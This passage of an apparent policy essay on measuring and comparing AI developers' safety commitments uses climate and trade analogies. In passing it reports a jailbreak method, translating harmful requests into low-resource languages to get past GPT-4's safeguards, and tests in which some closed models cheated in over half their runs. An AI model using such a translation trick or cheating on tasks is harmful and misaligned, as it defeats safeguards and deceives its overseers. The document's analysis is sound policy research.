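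Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, doubts that developers can wait for the rigor of the nuclear industry, because research on AI risk could take decades to mature. He recommends publishing rough commitments early and improving them. Critics would then focus less on the lack of rigor and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and resolve open questions. A scorer could count both, though frequent revision also makes it easier for a company to drop an inconvenient promise.

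Researchers have started to build the models that a risk limit would need. In 2025, a team led by SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each splits an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage. Human experts and language models playing the role of experts supplied the estimates, based on AI systems' performance on two hacking benchmarks. The team then ran many simulations to see how uncertainty in each estimate carried through to the total.

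The Forecasting Research Institute used a simpler method for biological risk that same year. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people:

| Situation | Median estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Without the new AI capability | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems | 1.5% |
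| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but further testing showed that a model released in April 2025 had already reached it. By the formula above, the safeguards remove 1.1 percentage points of risk, or at least 1,100 expected deaths a year. An AI developer couldn't claim the full amount for its own commitment, because part of the reduction would come from the companies that make DNA and the governments that would require them to screen orders.

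Medians like these can hide large disagreements. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by many of the same researchers, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median for "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, was 0.38 percent. The participants argued with one another for months and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning, but few changed their minds.

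That gap is about eightfold, the same as between the 0.25 percent and 2 percent rows in the worked example, where weight security drops from first place to last. A rater who publishes a single figure for risk removed is therefore taking a side in the dispute. Publishing the probabilities at which the order changes, such as the 1.2 and 1.7 percent above, would be more useful because readers could see which ranking follows from their own view of the danger.

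## How the choice of baseline changes the comparison

Any estimate of what a commitment costs, or how much risk it removes, compares the world with the commitment to a world without it. The second of these is the baseline, and a scorer usually has several to choose from. As a formula, a party's effort is

$$E = x - b$$

where $x$ is the party's conduct and $b$ is the baseline, both on a scale where higher means safer. The difference in effort between parties A and B is then

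$$E_A - E_B = (x_A - x_B) - (b_A - b_B)$$

If A and B have the same baseline, the last bracket is zero and the comparison depends only on their conduct. Otherwise, A can come out ahead of B just because A's baseline is lower.

Aldy and Pizer give a striking example from climate policy. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets for developed countries relative to their own emissions in 1990. But very few countries had meaningful climate policies before 1997, so 1997 would have been an equally plausible base year. The table sets each party's 1990 greenhouse gas emissions at 100 and works out the other levels from Aldy and Pizer's percentages:

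| | 1990 | 1997 | 2012 | Change since 1990 | Change since 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 100 | 61 | 68 | -32% | +12% |
| European Union | 100 | 94 | 81 | -19% | -14% |
| United States | 100 | 111 | 105 | +5% | -5% |

Russia ranks first of the three when measured from 1990 and last when measured from 1997. Its emissions fell by almost 40 percent in the early and mid-1990s because its economy changed drastically after the Cold War, and they were rising again by 2012. United States emissions appear to be growing on one baseline and shrinking on the other.

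AI commitments rarely specify a base year. Their baselines include the best model on the market, competitors' safeguards, a company's own earlier promises, and guesses about what the company would have done without the commitment.

### A frontier that moves

The commitments that the Biden White House secured in 2023 applied only to models more powerful than a baseline, which depended on when a company signed. Wang and colleagues quote both versions. For the seven companies that signed in July, the commitments covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. The baseline for the eight that signed in September was the company's own most advanced model.

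Suppose the best model in the industry scores 100 on some capability scale, and a smaller company's best model scores 60. If the smaller company then builds a model that scores 80, it has to test and report on that model under the September wording but not under the July wording. Both versions require the same thing of the company that already has the best model. The September wording is therefore stricter for companies behind the frontier. This probably explains the change, since a company like Adobe or Salesforce would have promised very little by signing the July version.

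The word "current" causes another problem. If it refers to July 2023, the pledge covers any model better than GPT-4 was then, which by now includes most new models from serious developers. If it refers to the day of each release, the July version covers only models that set a new record, and a company that always stays slightly behind the leader has no obligations under it. Wang and colleagues applied the same 30 indicators to both groups, so a company could lose a point over a model its pledge didn't cover.

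### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some frontier safety frameworks let a developer take its competitors' conduct into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a clause for cases where another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened
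- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support that claim.

Competitors matter even when OpenAI doesn't use this clause, because its Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two danger levels.

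Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes three promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
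| All competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these commitments guarantees a delay when competitors are close behind and careless, which may be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

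The policy also has rules for arguments about marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other developers' models already pose. If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

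Google DeepMind and Meta have used similar baselines. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework stated that the company's adoption of the recommended safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that matched a competitor's might not qualify. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

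Anthropic justifies these conditions by arguing that a careful company that stops alone may leave the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". OpenAI argues that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the total risk once a competitor has released a dangerous model. Both arguments have merit for misuse, since a criminal can turn to the least guarded model.

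The argument is much weaker for accidents and loss of control. The chance that a competitor's model might escape its developer's control doesn't make OpenAI's model less likely to escape. The two risks add up, so a second careless developer can nearly double the total risk.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. To see what could go wrong, suppose companies A, B and C have safeguards worth 90, 80 and 40 points, and A and B have promised only to stay more protective than the worst competitor. A and B can then both drop to 41. A's effort relative to C falls from 50 points to 1 but is still positive, so A can truthfully say that it does more than C. A's effort relative to its own earlier level is -49. If C then drops to 20, A and B can drop to 21.

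OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent most of this, provided that OpenAI assesses the risk correctly. The framework leaves that assessment to OpenAI.

### Small additions to a growing total

A limit on marginal risk can fail even if every company obeys it. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI disaster is 1 percent, and developers agree that no new model may increase the existing risk by more than a tenth. If each release uses its full allowance, the risk after $n$ releases is

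$$R_n = 1\% \times 1.1^n$$

| Releases | Total yearly risk | Percentage points added by the latest release | Increase over the original 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.61% | 0.15 | 61% |
| 10 | 2.59% | 0.24 | 159% |
| 20 | 6.73% | 0.61 | 573% |

Five developers that each release four models a year would reach the last row within a year. The risk would then be almost seven times as high, even though no developer had broken the agreement. The twentieth model would also be allowed to add six times as much risk as the first.

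If the developers had instead agreed to keep the total below 1.5 percent, the fifth release would have broken the limit. The fifth developer would then bear the whole burden of staying under it, although the first four added most of the risk. The developers would therefore need to agree in advance on how to divide the 1.5 percent.

The real danger may grow more slowly than the table shows, because people often stop using an older model when a new one replaces it. In its policy, Anthropic guards against the worst version of the problem by promising to acknowledge significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is small. That promise covers only what Anthropic says about the risk and doesn't limit how large the risk can be.

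OpenAI and Anthropic use fixed baselines to decide whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's "High" level for biological weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons uses as its baseline what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. A new model therefore can't be judged harmless merely because last year's model could do the same things. It would make sense to measure any relaxation of safeguards from a fixed date too.

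### Broken promises and promises never made

Unlike most companies, Anthropic had a strong pledge to weaken. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what competitors did. In February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The new version also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

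Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. As an example of the third, it cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

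Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called such changes at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta a "moving goalpost". One of them, Stuart Russell, said that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is "demonstrably unsafe". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

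An index has to decide how to treat a company like this next to one that never promised much. Suppose a scorer rates the strength of two companies' pledges out of 100:

| | Earlier pledge | Current pledge | Score based on the current pledge | Score based on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80 | 50 | 50 | -30 |
| Company B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A score based only on the change ranks B first, although A still promises much more. Like a score for compliance alone, it also rewards companies for promising little. A score based only on the current pledge ranks A first, but it lets a company be praised for years for a strong promise, then drop it without penalty just before it becomes hard to keep. The AI Safety Index uses absolute standards, so it is open to the same problem.

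A reasonable compromise is to score the current pledge and multiply the score by the chance that the pledge will still be in force when its conditions arise. If A's record suggests a 60 percent chance, its 50 points become 30, which is still more than B could earn with a perfect record. A would fall behind B only if that chance were below 40 percent. The percentage would be a rough judgment, but a scorer could base it on the share of a company's earlier promises that were still in force when their conditions arose.

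The scorer should also ask what the old pledge achieved while it lasted. Anthropic credits its earlier policy with pushing it to develop filters against biological and chemical weapons, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. If that is right, the pledge did more good than a weak pledge that never changed. But Anthropic also writes that it met the earlier requirements at "reasonable costs" and chose to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. The pledge therefore ended before its most demanding part took effect.

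OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August 2026, and Axios reports that it also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level. The Preparedness Framework had required OpenAI to halt the development of Critical models until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI showed real restraint compared with competitors that kept training, but by the standard of its own framework, it mostly did what it had promised. It still deserves some credit for acting before it had formally classified the model.

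A conditional promise can add to what a party does rather than reduce it. Aldy and Pizer note that before the 2009 Copenhagen summit's pledges took effect, the European Union and Japan each offered deeper emissions cuts if other developed countries made comparable ones. A scorer could record such a promise as two numbers, one for what the party will do regardless and one for what it will do if others join. For Anthropic, these would be its own plans and its promises to match careful competitors. Averaging the two numbers would hide the most useful information, which is how much more the party would do in response to others.

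### What would have happened anyway

The baseline closest to the meaning of effort is what a party would have done without the commitment, but nobody can observe that. In the reports that Wang and colleagues want from signatories, a company would explain whether it changed its conduct because of the pledge, but it has an obvious interest in saying yes.

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay runs through the December holidays. If the training run would have started ten days later anyway because staff were on vacation, the delay adds 32 days, not 42. But if the run would have started in November and continued over Christmas while staff were away, the holidays don't reduce the delay. The scorer needs to know when the run would have started, which depends partly on when the chips would have arrived and whether the training data were ready.

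A baseline set by legal duties moves when the law changes. Laws in California and New York now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic lists the EU's code of practice alongside them. No law required a company to publish a safety framework in 2023. If a company that did so publishes an almost identical one in 2026, the new document counts as zero effort against the legal baseline, although the company's customers are no less safe than before.

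OpenAI (2026) makes it a little easier to separate legally required practices from additional ones. In May 2026, the company published a separate "Frontier Governance Framework" explaining how its practices meet legal requirements, and said that its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. A scorer could count only the extra practices as the company's effort and credit the legal minimum to the government that passed the law. This would avoid counting the same safeguard twice in a total for companies and governments.

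Subtracting what the law requires from a company's effort still treats two kinds of company unfairly. A company that breaks the law should score below zero, since compliance isn't automatic. A company whose voluntary policy helped bring about the law deserves some credit for it, but the subtraction lowers its score instead. Anthropic, for example, says the principles behind its own policy informed early AI legislation.

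The choice of baseline, either past trends or what would have happened anyway, also affects when a promise applies. Anthropic's policy treats AI research as dramatically accelerated if progress in AI capabilities doubles and AI's contribution to research is plausibly a substantial cause. Suppose progress ran at 10 points a year before AI contributed much to research. It still runs at 10 points today, but without AI's help it would have slowed to 4. Progress is then no faster than in the past, but two and a half times as fast as it would have been without AI's help.

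In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that such a case would not cross its threshold. It reasoned that steady progress suggests the trend will continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is sensible for a warning about speed. But AI could then do most of the work of AI research without triggering the promises for highly capable models, as long as other sources of progress ran out and AI couldn't yet replace the researchers entirely.

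### Raising the baseline first

A party can improve its score by choosing a flattering baseline. In 2021 the United States pledged to cut its emissions by 50 to 52 percent from their 2005 level, which looked close to the EU's pledge of 55 percent below 1990. Bove (2021), in *Can We Trust Climate Pledges?*, calculates that the American cut was only about 41 percent measured from 1990. Japan chose 2013, when it was burning more coal after shutting down its nuclear reactors. Its emissions that year were 10.8 percent above the 1990 level, so a cut of 46 percent from 2013 is about 40 percent from 1990.

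A party can also change the baseline, for instance by polluting more while negotiations are under way. An AI developer could do this without changing its conduct. Suppose a company plans to start a training run on January 12 but tells the public it will start on January 1. If it then announces a six-week delay and starts on February 12, it gets credit for 42 days although the real delay was 31. The company could also announce a plan to use twice as much compute as it needs, and then agree to halve that amount.

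A fixed date in the past prevents parties from manipulating the baseline after talks begin. Aldy and Pizer point out that the choice of date is still controversial, because an earlier date favors parties that acted early. For AI companies, a baseline of July 2023 would give Anthropic and OpenAI credit for their first safety frameworks, whereas a baseline of July 2026 would give them credit only for what they add after that date. Fixed dates also work badly for young companies such as xAI, which had only just announced itself in July 2023 and had not released a model.

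Scorers can avoid relying on one date by showing several baselines side by side. For Anthropic's current promises to delay development, this would give:

| Baseline | Anthropic's 2026 policy in comparison |
|---|---|
| A developer with no published framework | Stronger |
| A legal duty only to publish a framework | Stronger |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Weaker, because the promises to delay now depend on competitors |
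| Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry | Weaker, because it won't commit to following them alone |

These four comparisons are all correct, but a reader who saw only one could easily be misled. Anthropic has promised to keep its old safety roadmaps online, report changes to them, and disclose when it misses a goal, which should make it easier to compare the company with its own earlier plans.

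For delays and compute limits, the best baseline is probably a forecast that the developer can't revise later. Each developer could give an outside evaluator its planned start dates and training compute well before any talks begin, and the evaluator could publish them once they were no longer commercially sensitive. Developers would still have a reason to inflate their plans, so the evaluator should compare their past plans with what happened. If a developer's training runs usually start three weeks late for ordinary reasons, only three weeks of a six-week delay should count as effort.

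## Who gains and who loses when commitments are aggregated

Even when everyone accepts the baseline, the choice of a common scale can affect who a commitment protects and can shift its burden from one developer to another. A total also may not show who is protected, because average risk can fall while risk rises for some people.

Climate policy offers a simple example of a moving burden. Governments convert methane into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide so that they can add the two gases together. Methane traps far more heat but breaks down within a decade or so, so the conversion depends on the period. A ton of methane counts as about 28 tons of carbon dioxide over 100 years and about 80 tons over 20 years. The table uses rough figures for the early 2020s, in millions of tons, and leaves out deforestation and other gases:

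| | Carbon dioxide | Methane | Total over 100 years | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 480 | 20 | 1,040 | 2,080 |
| Japan | 1,050 | 1 | 1,078 | 1,130 |

The two countries look about equally responsible over 100 years, but Brazil, with its huge cattle herds, looks almost twice as responsible over 20 years. Both periods are valid, and the shorter one suits people who worry most about warming in the next few decades.

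### Which developers a limit stops first

Limits on AI have the same property. In October 2026 the French company Mistral launched Large 4, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared it with several Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives the models' scores and the number of parameters each uses per token. The compute estimates below use the $6ND$ formula and assume that every developer trained on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess.

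| Model | Parameters used per token | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 104 billion | $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ | 44 |
| Mistral Large 4 | About 50 billion | $9.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 38 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 billion | $7.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 46 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | $7.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 45 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 billion | $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 42 |

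On these assumptions, a compute limit of $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would stop Mistral but allow three more capable models. A capability limit of 43 would allow Mistral and stop Xiaomi. Compute limits are hardest on developers that get less capability from each operation.

A perplexity limit most restricts developers that improve their models through pretraining, so it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Such a limit would barely have constrained OpenAI for years. As thezvi points out, the perplexity of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though they became much more capable.

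A limit on general capability stops the leaders first and gives everyone else time to catch up. By Anthropic's own index, its models are ahead of OpenAI's, so Anthropic's preference for capability measures over perplexity doesn't look self-serving, at least in the short run.

Safeguards can upset this order if evaluators test the public version of a model. Artificial Analysis also ran three cybersecurity tests, and the models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined some of the tasks:

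| Model | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench | CyberGym | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 51% | 16% | 82% | 50% |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 37% | 0% | 33% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 27% | 1% | 29% |

A limit of 40 percent would stop only Mistral. Without CyberGym, the order reverses, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaging 50 percent and Mistral's Large 4 about 34 percent. Mistral's higher average with CyberGym included reflects a real gap in what a criminal could do with the public models, but it is misleading about which company has built the most dangerous system, since OpenAI's staff, or a thief with the weights, could switch the refusals off. A capability limit should therefore use tests without refusals, and safeguards should be scored separately.

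Fixed costs also take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. A $5 million audit is 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 5 percent for one that earns $100 million.

### Open-weight developers

Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so anyone can download and modify them. It came last in the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* and blamed the method. It told Axios that companies that use its models decide how to deploy them and "can build in the specific safety controls their context requires". It added that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk. According to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, Mistral said that the criteria suited closed models and that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

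Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that the company hadn't answered its survey. In an interview for Krishan's (2026) *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Tegmark and a colleague also cautioned against explaining the ranking by openness, since xAI, whose models are closed, scores close to DeepSeek, whose models are open. Tegmark declined to speculate about whether the top three companies do well because they are American or because they are rich and experienced.

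The indicators are better evidence of whether the index treats openness fairly than the comparison with xAI, which shows only that a closed developer can fail too. One of the nine indicators on current harms covers whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by further training, and the Future of Life Institute treats published weights as a weakness there. On another, which covers privacy, it treats them as a strength because a hospital or law firm can run the model on its own computers.

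Even if the first of these is unfair, it can't explain Mistral's last place. If all nine indicators counted equally, raising Mistral from an F to an A on that one would add

$$\frac{4.0}{9 \times 6} \approx 0.07$$

to its total, for a score of 0.40. DeepSeek has 0.47 and also publishes its weights, so the same correction would raise its score too.

Z.ai publishes the weights of its best models, yet it scored highest of any company in the index on AIR-Bench, which tests how often models refuse harmful requests. Its model refused 94 percent of them, compared with 93 percent for OpenAI's and 40 percent for Mistral's. Publishing weights evidently doesn't prevent a developer from training a model to refuse. Mistral also had no published safety framework, though any developer can write one.

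The gap in misuse protection is real, because a criminal who downloads a model won't add the controls that a bank would, and the developer can't take the model back. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also did worst in a new tracker of how AI agents behave. But closed models aren't reliably better. In tests the security startup Gray Swan published the same month, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7, both closed, cheated in more than half of their runs.

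Mistral has a better case on two other points. The index has no indicator for the benefit of spreading control over AI among more companies, and part of Mistral's grade for existential safety reflects a disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Constantin (2026) reports in *'A cover for the negligence'* that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed the American safety debate as a cover for his rivals' negligence and said Mistral would not slow down. A panel that worries about catastrophe will give a company a lower grade for that attitude.

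### Chinese developers under state regulation

American developers tend to publish their own safety policies, while Chinese developers mostly follow rules set by the state. Chinese law requires security assessments before some AI services launch and requires labels on AI-generated content. Penalties include suspension of the service and fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover. An index based only on company policies would leave out these legal requirements and penalties.

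The Future of Life Institute tries to correct for bias against Chinese companies by giving reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules in each domain. For watermarking, a zero for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba would have been biased because a national standard requires labels. The institute's evidence sheet credits them on that basis, while it lists no text watermark for Anthropic or Mistral.

However, the institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly covers the risks of frontier AI. If a Chinese company also publishes nothing about how it assesses those risks, its failing grade for risk assessment probably reflects a real gap, though it may do some testing in private. Reviewers criticized leaving the most extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity". That description seems fair as long as the government has no rule on those risks.

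Giving companies credit for the laws that bind them can also be too generous. A legal duty doesn't guarantee good conduct. China's cybersecurity authorities named Z.ai's chatbot for collecting more information than users had authorized. China's main rules on generative AI also cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they give little protection to someone in Kenya who runs a downloaded DeepSeek model.

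A scorer could avoid most of these problems by reporting two numbers, one for the protection that users in a given country have, whatever its source, and one for what the company does beyond its legal duties. For example, Z.ai might score well on the first number in China but badly on the second in every country.

### Companies with no weights to secure

Some of the companies that scored zero for model weight security under the 2023 White House pledge largely don't develop models, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this commitment was inappropriate for them. A zero isn't evidence about such a company's safety unless the company stores other companies' weights, in which case the score may reflect a real gap in security.

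Meta's zero raises a different problem, because the commitment covered "proprietary and unreleased" weights and Meta published the weights of its main models at the time. Once published, those weights no longer needed protection from theft. Meta's security before release still mattered, and so did its decision to publish, but a score for keeping weights secret is a poor way to judge that decision.

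A scorer can treat an item that doesn't apply in three ways. Suppose three of 30 indicators don't apply to a company, and it meets 15 of the other 27:

| Treatment of the three items | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 15/30 = 50% |
| Leave them out | 15/27 = 56% |
| Count them as successes | 18/30 = 60% |

Leaving out commitments that don't apply to a company is the most sensible option, because the company then neither gains nor loses from them. Counting them as successes can distort a whole category. For watermarking, the average was 92 percent across all 16 companies but 84 percent among the eight that made images or sound.

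### When average risk falls but one group's risk rises

The people whom commitments are supposed to protect can also gain or lose from aggregation. Suppose a chatbot has 90 million users who speak a majority language and 10 million who speak a minority language. The developer replaces its safety filter with one that works better in the majority language and worse in the other:

| | Majority-language users | Minority-language users | Everyone |
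|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms per million users, before | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Serious harms per million users, after | 60 | 200 | 74 |
| Total harms, before | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total harms, after | 5,400 | 2,000 | 7,400 |

Average risk has fallen by 26 percent, so the developer could truthfully report a large improvement. But the risk to minority-language users has doubled.

Real gaps between languages have been much larger. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University tested 520 harmful requests on GPT-4. Fewer than 1 percent succeeded in English. When the researchers used a public translation tool to put them into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, 79 percent succeeded in at least one of the four. Newer models may well do better, but an average can hide a gap this large. If 95 percent of a test's prompts were in English and succeeded 1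 percent of the time, and the other 5 percent succeeded 79 percent of the time, the overall success rate would be only 4.9 percent.

That weakness endangers everyone, because an English-speaking attacker can also exploit it with a translation tool. Other failures mainly affect people who speak languages with little training data. Yue Deng and colleagues found in 2023 that when people asked ChatGPT or GPT-4 harmful questions without trying to get around the safeguards, they were about three times as likely to get harmful content in these languages as in widely used ones.

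Some measures that raise a score can burden a particular group. Watermarking text earns credit in the AI Safety Index, but OpenAI has held back its own method partly because it could stigmatize non-native English speakers, many of whom use AI to help write.

Nationality can matter as much as language. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organizations, so they could repair security flaws before criminals had similar tools. NDTV reports that the US government barred foreigners from using Mythos in June and lifted the ban on June 30. The early repairs helped anyone who used the repaired software, in any country. But a foreign bank with its own software couldn't check it with Mythos during the ban, and a count of flaws repaired worldwide wouldn't show this.

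A company's promises can also protect people in one country but not those in another. Anthropic has the best grade for current harms in the index, and reviewers praised its refusal to allow domestic surveillance, a limit that mainly protects Americans. They also criticized its military work. Press reports have suggested that the US military may have used Claude in selecting targets in Iran, including a girls' school where a strike killed many children. Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied this when the institute collected its evidence. A measure of harm per user would leave out people in a war zone, because they aren't customers.

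### Weights for groups

One response is to give harm to the worse-protected group more weight. In the chatbot example, let harm to a minority-language user count $w$ times as much as harm to a majority-language user. The new filter prevents 3,600 harms in the majority and causes 1,000 in the minority, so the change in weighted harm is

$$-3{,}600 + 1{,}000w$$

The filter is an improvement if $w$ is below 3.6 and a setback if it is higher. Common ways of averaging imply very different weights:

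| Rule | Harm before | Harm after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every person equally | 100 | 74 | 26% safer |
| Count each language equally | 100 | 130 | 30% more dangerous |
| Count only the worst-protected group | 100 | 200 | Twice as dangerous |

Counting each language equally gives every minority-language user nine times the weight of a majority-language user. A benchmark designer who averages results from 100 prompts in each language makes this choice, perhaps without noticing.

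Testing cannot show which weight is right, because the choice is moral. The argument for counting everyone equally is that 2,600 fewer people suffer serious harm, and an injury is just as bad when it happens to someone in a large group. The argument against it is that the developer has made some people less safe to benefit others, who may already have better doctors, courts and consumer protection in their own language. A scorer who prefers the first argument should still publish the group figures, so that readers who prefer the second can recalculate.

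### The case for a single total

Farm trade rules show both the appeal and the danger of using a total. Under a World Trade Organization agreement that took effect in 1995, rich countries promised to cut their most trade-distorting farm support by 20 percent over six years. The limit applied to a single figure, the Total Aggregate Measurement of Support, so a government could increase support for one crop by cutting it for others.

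The limit for the United States was $19.1 billion from 2000 onward, and in 2001 it reported about $14.4 billion. But its support for cotton had grown from about $30 million in 1995 to about $2.8 billion. Brazil brought a case, and in 2004 a WTO panel found that American subsidies had significantly suppressed the world price of cotton, so the limit on total support had not protected Brazilian cotton farmers.

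Still, the flexibility helped governments reach an agreement, and it can make commitments much cheaper. Suppose two AI developers together have to remove ten units of risk, and each unit costs developer A $1 million and developer B $4 million. If each has to remove five, the cost is $25 million. If only the total matters, A can remove all ten for $10 million, and B can pay A for part of the work. This makes sense when the same people face both risks, but much less sense when B's customers stay in danger while A's become safer.

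A total also limits special pleading. Mistral would like credit for openness, Chinese companies could ask for credit for obeying the law, and a company with a poor security record could argue that security matters less in its business. If a scorer grants every request, each company can come first on its own scale. Under a single formula, any extra weight a company gets for its strengths also applies to its competitors.

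### Breakdowns, minimum levels and separate scales

The easiest remedy is a dashboard, which can show much more detail than the index's six domain grades. For example, on HELM Safety, another benchmark the index uses as evidence, Mistral averaged 0.67 out of 1 across five tests, scoring at least 0.90 on three but only 0.14 on a test of social discrimination. The breakdown also lets readers question the low score. Each question on that test has three possible answers, so guessing would earn about 0.33. A lower score may mean that the scoring software often failed to recognize Mistral's answers. For commitments that affect the public, a useful breakdown would also cover languages, regions and age groups.

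A minimum level for each item goes further, because a party can't offset a failure there with successes elsewhere. A draft WTO deal in 2008 similarly included separate limits on support for each product, but the talks failed. An AI developer could promise that no update will raise the risk to any language group. In the chatbot example, this promise would block the new filter until the developer fixed it for minority-language users. If the repair took a year, 3,600 majority-language users would suffer harm that the filter could have prevented. A minimum level encourages solutions that avoid this harm, such as using the new filter only in the majority language.

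For burdens on companies, the best remedy is probably to extend Wang and colleagues' advice on targeting from the commitments to the scales, with a separate scale for each role:

| Role | What to score |
|---|---|
| Developer of closed models | Protection of weights, monitoring of use |
| Developer of open-weight models | Tests before release, with refusals removed |
| Company that hosts others' models | Security of stored weights, response to abuse |
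| Company that builds products on others' models | Tests of the product in its customers' languages |

A company with several roles would get several scores. Google, for example, develops closed models but also publishes the weights of smaller ones. But some scales should be harder to do well on than others. If publishing a model's weights creates more risk than keeping them secret, the open-weight scale should require stronger evidence before release. Otherwise, companies could avoid stricter requirements by changing roles.

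## What happens when a score is used in bargaining and public rating

Giving each kind of company its own scale is fairer to the companies, but it also gives negotiators more numbers to argue about. Some economists who study climate talks instead recommend negotiating over a single number that applies to everyone.

### One common value instead of separate promises

When countries negotiate separate emissions caps, each one gains from a looser cap of its own, whatever the others agree to. In *Internalizing the Climate Externality*, Weitzman proposes that they negotiate one minimum price on carbon instead. A country that pushes for a low price saves money at home but also lets every other country pollute more, an effect Weitzman calls a "countervailing force" against self-interest. Each country would keep the revenue it collected and could reach the minimum price through a tax, tradable permits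 or a mixture.

The preface to *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple game to show how much the rule matters. Ten selfish players have $10 each, and each chooses how much to pledge to a common pot. The organizers double the pot and divide it equally, so every dollar put in returns 20 cents to each player. If all players must pay exactly what they pledged, each dollar given loses the giver 80 cents, so everyone pledges nothing and keeps $10.

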